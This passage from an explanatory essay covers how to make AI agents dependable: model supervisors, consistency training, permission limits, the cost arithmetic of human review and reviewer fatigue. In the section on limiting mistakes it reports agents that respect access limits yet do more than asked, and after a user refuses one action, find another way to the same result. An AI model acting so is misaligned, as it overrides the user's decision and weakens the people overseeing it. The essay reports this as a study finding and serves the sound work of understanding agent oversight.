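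For many tasks, nobody can write a sound checker. An airline's program can verify that a ticket has insurance and that no leg has been flown, but not that the customer is really ill or that a message describes her options fairly. Kambhampati and colleagues allow language models to judge softer qualities, such as style, but these judgments are not guaranteed to be correct.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) tested models as supervisors that could step in while another agent was working. Across 87 runs, the two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had net scores of 29.1 and 27.5 points for damage prevented. They wrote several times as much reasoning at each checkpoint as GPT-6.1 Sol. As a group, the supervisors raised false alarms on 8% of successful runs by weaker agents and 18% of those by a stronger Qwen agent. Some of these interventions did little harm because the agent still completed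 the task. A model can therefore be a useful supervisor, but it can't give the assurance of a sound checker.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train agents to behave more consistently. Earlier reinforcement learning made small models less greedy in bandit games by rewarding them for higher payouts. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, instead rewarded agents for behaving the same way from run to run, whether or not they succeeded.

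Their measure compares two independent runs that start from the same point in a conversation. At each turn t, GPT-4.1 compares the two actions and gives a difference d of 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. The divergence from starting point s is the expected total, with less weight on later turns:

U(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ) ]

With γ = 0.8, as in the experiments, the total is 1 for two runs that contradict each other only on the first turn, and it approaches 5 for long runs that contradict each other on every turn. A small neural network learns to predict U from the conversation so far, and reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for keeping the prediction low.

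The researchers tested Qwen models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on two tool-use benchmarks, τ²-Bench and ToolSandbox. They divided the variation in each agent's progress between runs by its average progress. This ratio fell by 2.6% to 50.5% in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and rose by 14.2% in the other. Average final progress improved in all eight.

These results are weaker than they look. The measure divides the variation between runs by average progress, so it falls when an agent makes more progress, even if its runs vary as much as before. On τ²-Bench, the smallest model's average progress score rose by 37%, which alone would lower the measure by about 27%, compared with the reported reduction of 30.9%. The main experiments also used only eight test tasks per benchmark.

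Consistency training cut the 7-billion-parameter model's directly measured divergence by 52.8% on ToolSandbox but left it practically unchanged on τ²-Bench. On τ²-Bench, ordinary training on successful examples raised that model's success rate from 11.2% to 25.0%, while consistency training raised it only to 12.5%.

An agent that always failed in the same way would get a perfect consistency reward. The agents in these experiments didn't learn to do this, probably because they could already make some progress before training. But on one τ²-Bench task, the model failed more often after training. The measure can also penalize harmless differences. If the agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and books them in the opposite order in the other, both turns count as contradictions.

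### Limiting what a mistake can do

An organization can reduce the harm from any remaining errors by giving the agent access only to the records it needs, requiring confirmation before important actions, and delaying those actions long enough for someone to cancel them. For example, an agent with read-only access to a live database can't delete it, even if it misunderstands an instruction.

Permissions alone don't keep an agent to its task. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents could respect every access limit and still do more than the user had asked. After a user refused one action, an agent might look for another way to get the same result, even if the user had meant to rule out the result itself.

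The value of these safeguards depends on the cost of failure. The following figures are invented. Suppose each success is worth $20 to a business and each failure costs it $500. If the agent fails a fraction f of the time, the average value of a task is

20(1 − f) − 500f

This reaches zero at f = 20/520, or 3.8%. An agent that fails more often loses money.

Now suppose that a person reviews every result for $5 and catches 90% of the failures before they do harm. A caught failure costs only the $20 that a success would have brought in. The remaining 10% of failures still cost $500 each:

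20(1 − f) − 0.1 × 500f − 5

The break-even failure rate is now 15/70, or 21%. The table shows how it changes under other assumptions.

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|
| No review | 3.8% |
| $5 review that catches 90% of failures | 21% |
| $5 review that catches 50% of failures | 5.6% |
| $5 review that catches 10% of failures | 3.2% |
| No review, but a failure costs $50 because staff can undo most of the damage | 29% |

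In this example, reducing the cost of each failure helps more than reviewing every result, as long as somebody notices failures in time to undo the damage. At the break-even point, a review that catches only 10% of failures costs more than it saves. If the reviewer catches 90% of failures, the $5 review saves more than it costs only when the agent fails more than about 1.1% of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why an agent can be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. With these invented figures, the business would lose $32 per task if the agent worked alone. It would earn $8 per task with a reviewer who caught 90% of the failures, but lose $12 with one who caught only half. Rabanser and colleagues argue that human review allowed coding assistants to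 become popular despite their imperfect reliability.

### When reviewers tire or trust too much

The usual objection to human review is that reviewers stop paying attention. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping reviews when short of time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify this *approval fatigue* as a core vulnerability.

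*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked each time, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. These numbers don't show how much riskier automatic approval is, since nobody knows how many users approve actions automatically without trouble.

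In 31 reports, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain any code. Even an attentive person can't judge such a request without opening the file, so asking more often would not help.

Careful reviewers miss problems too. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected the results, but these checks could not reveal the silent defects in the code. Their success at finding defects varied substantially between tasks, but they were about equally confident on all of them. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to which code was safe.

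Asking for fewer, better-chosen reviews is a partial answer. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) gives a model for deciding when an agent should pause for confirmation. The model compares the time a check takes with the time a person would otherwise spend finding the first mistake, correcting it and waiting for the agent to redo everything after it. Unreliable steps therefore get more checks. In one five-step example, the model puts checks after the second and third steps, then lets the agent do the last two without a pause.

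Forty-eight people tried this method with simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. They finished 13.54% faster on average than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the method to the single check. Checking every step would have been less popular, and one participant in an earlier pilot said they would rather do the task themselves.

The model assumes that people recognize a mistake when they look at it. In the pilot, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of these, they saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked where it began, because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Checking at the right moments saves time, but the reviewer still needs to know what a correct result looks like.

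Businesses already limit how many steps agents take on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued for having people review only uncertain or high-impact actions. This requires the agent, or the software around it, to identify those actions correctly.

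Agents with similar success rates can need different amounts of human review to reach the same reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks.
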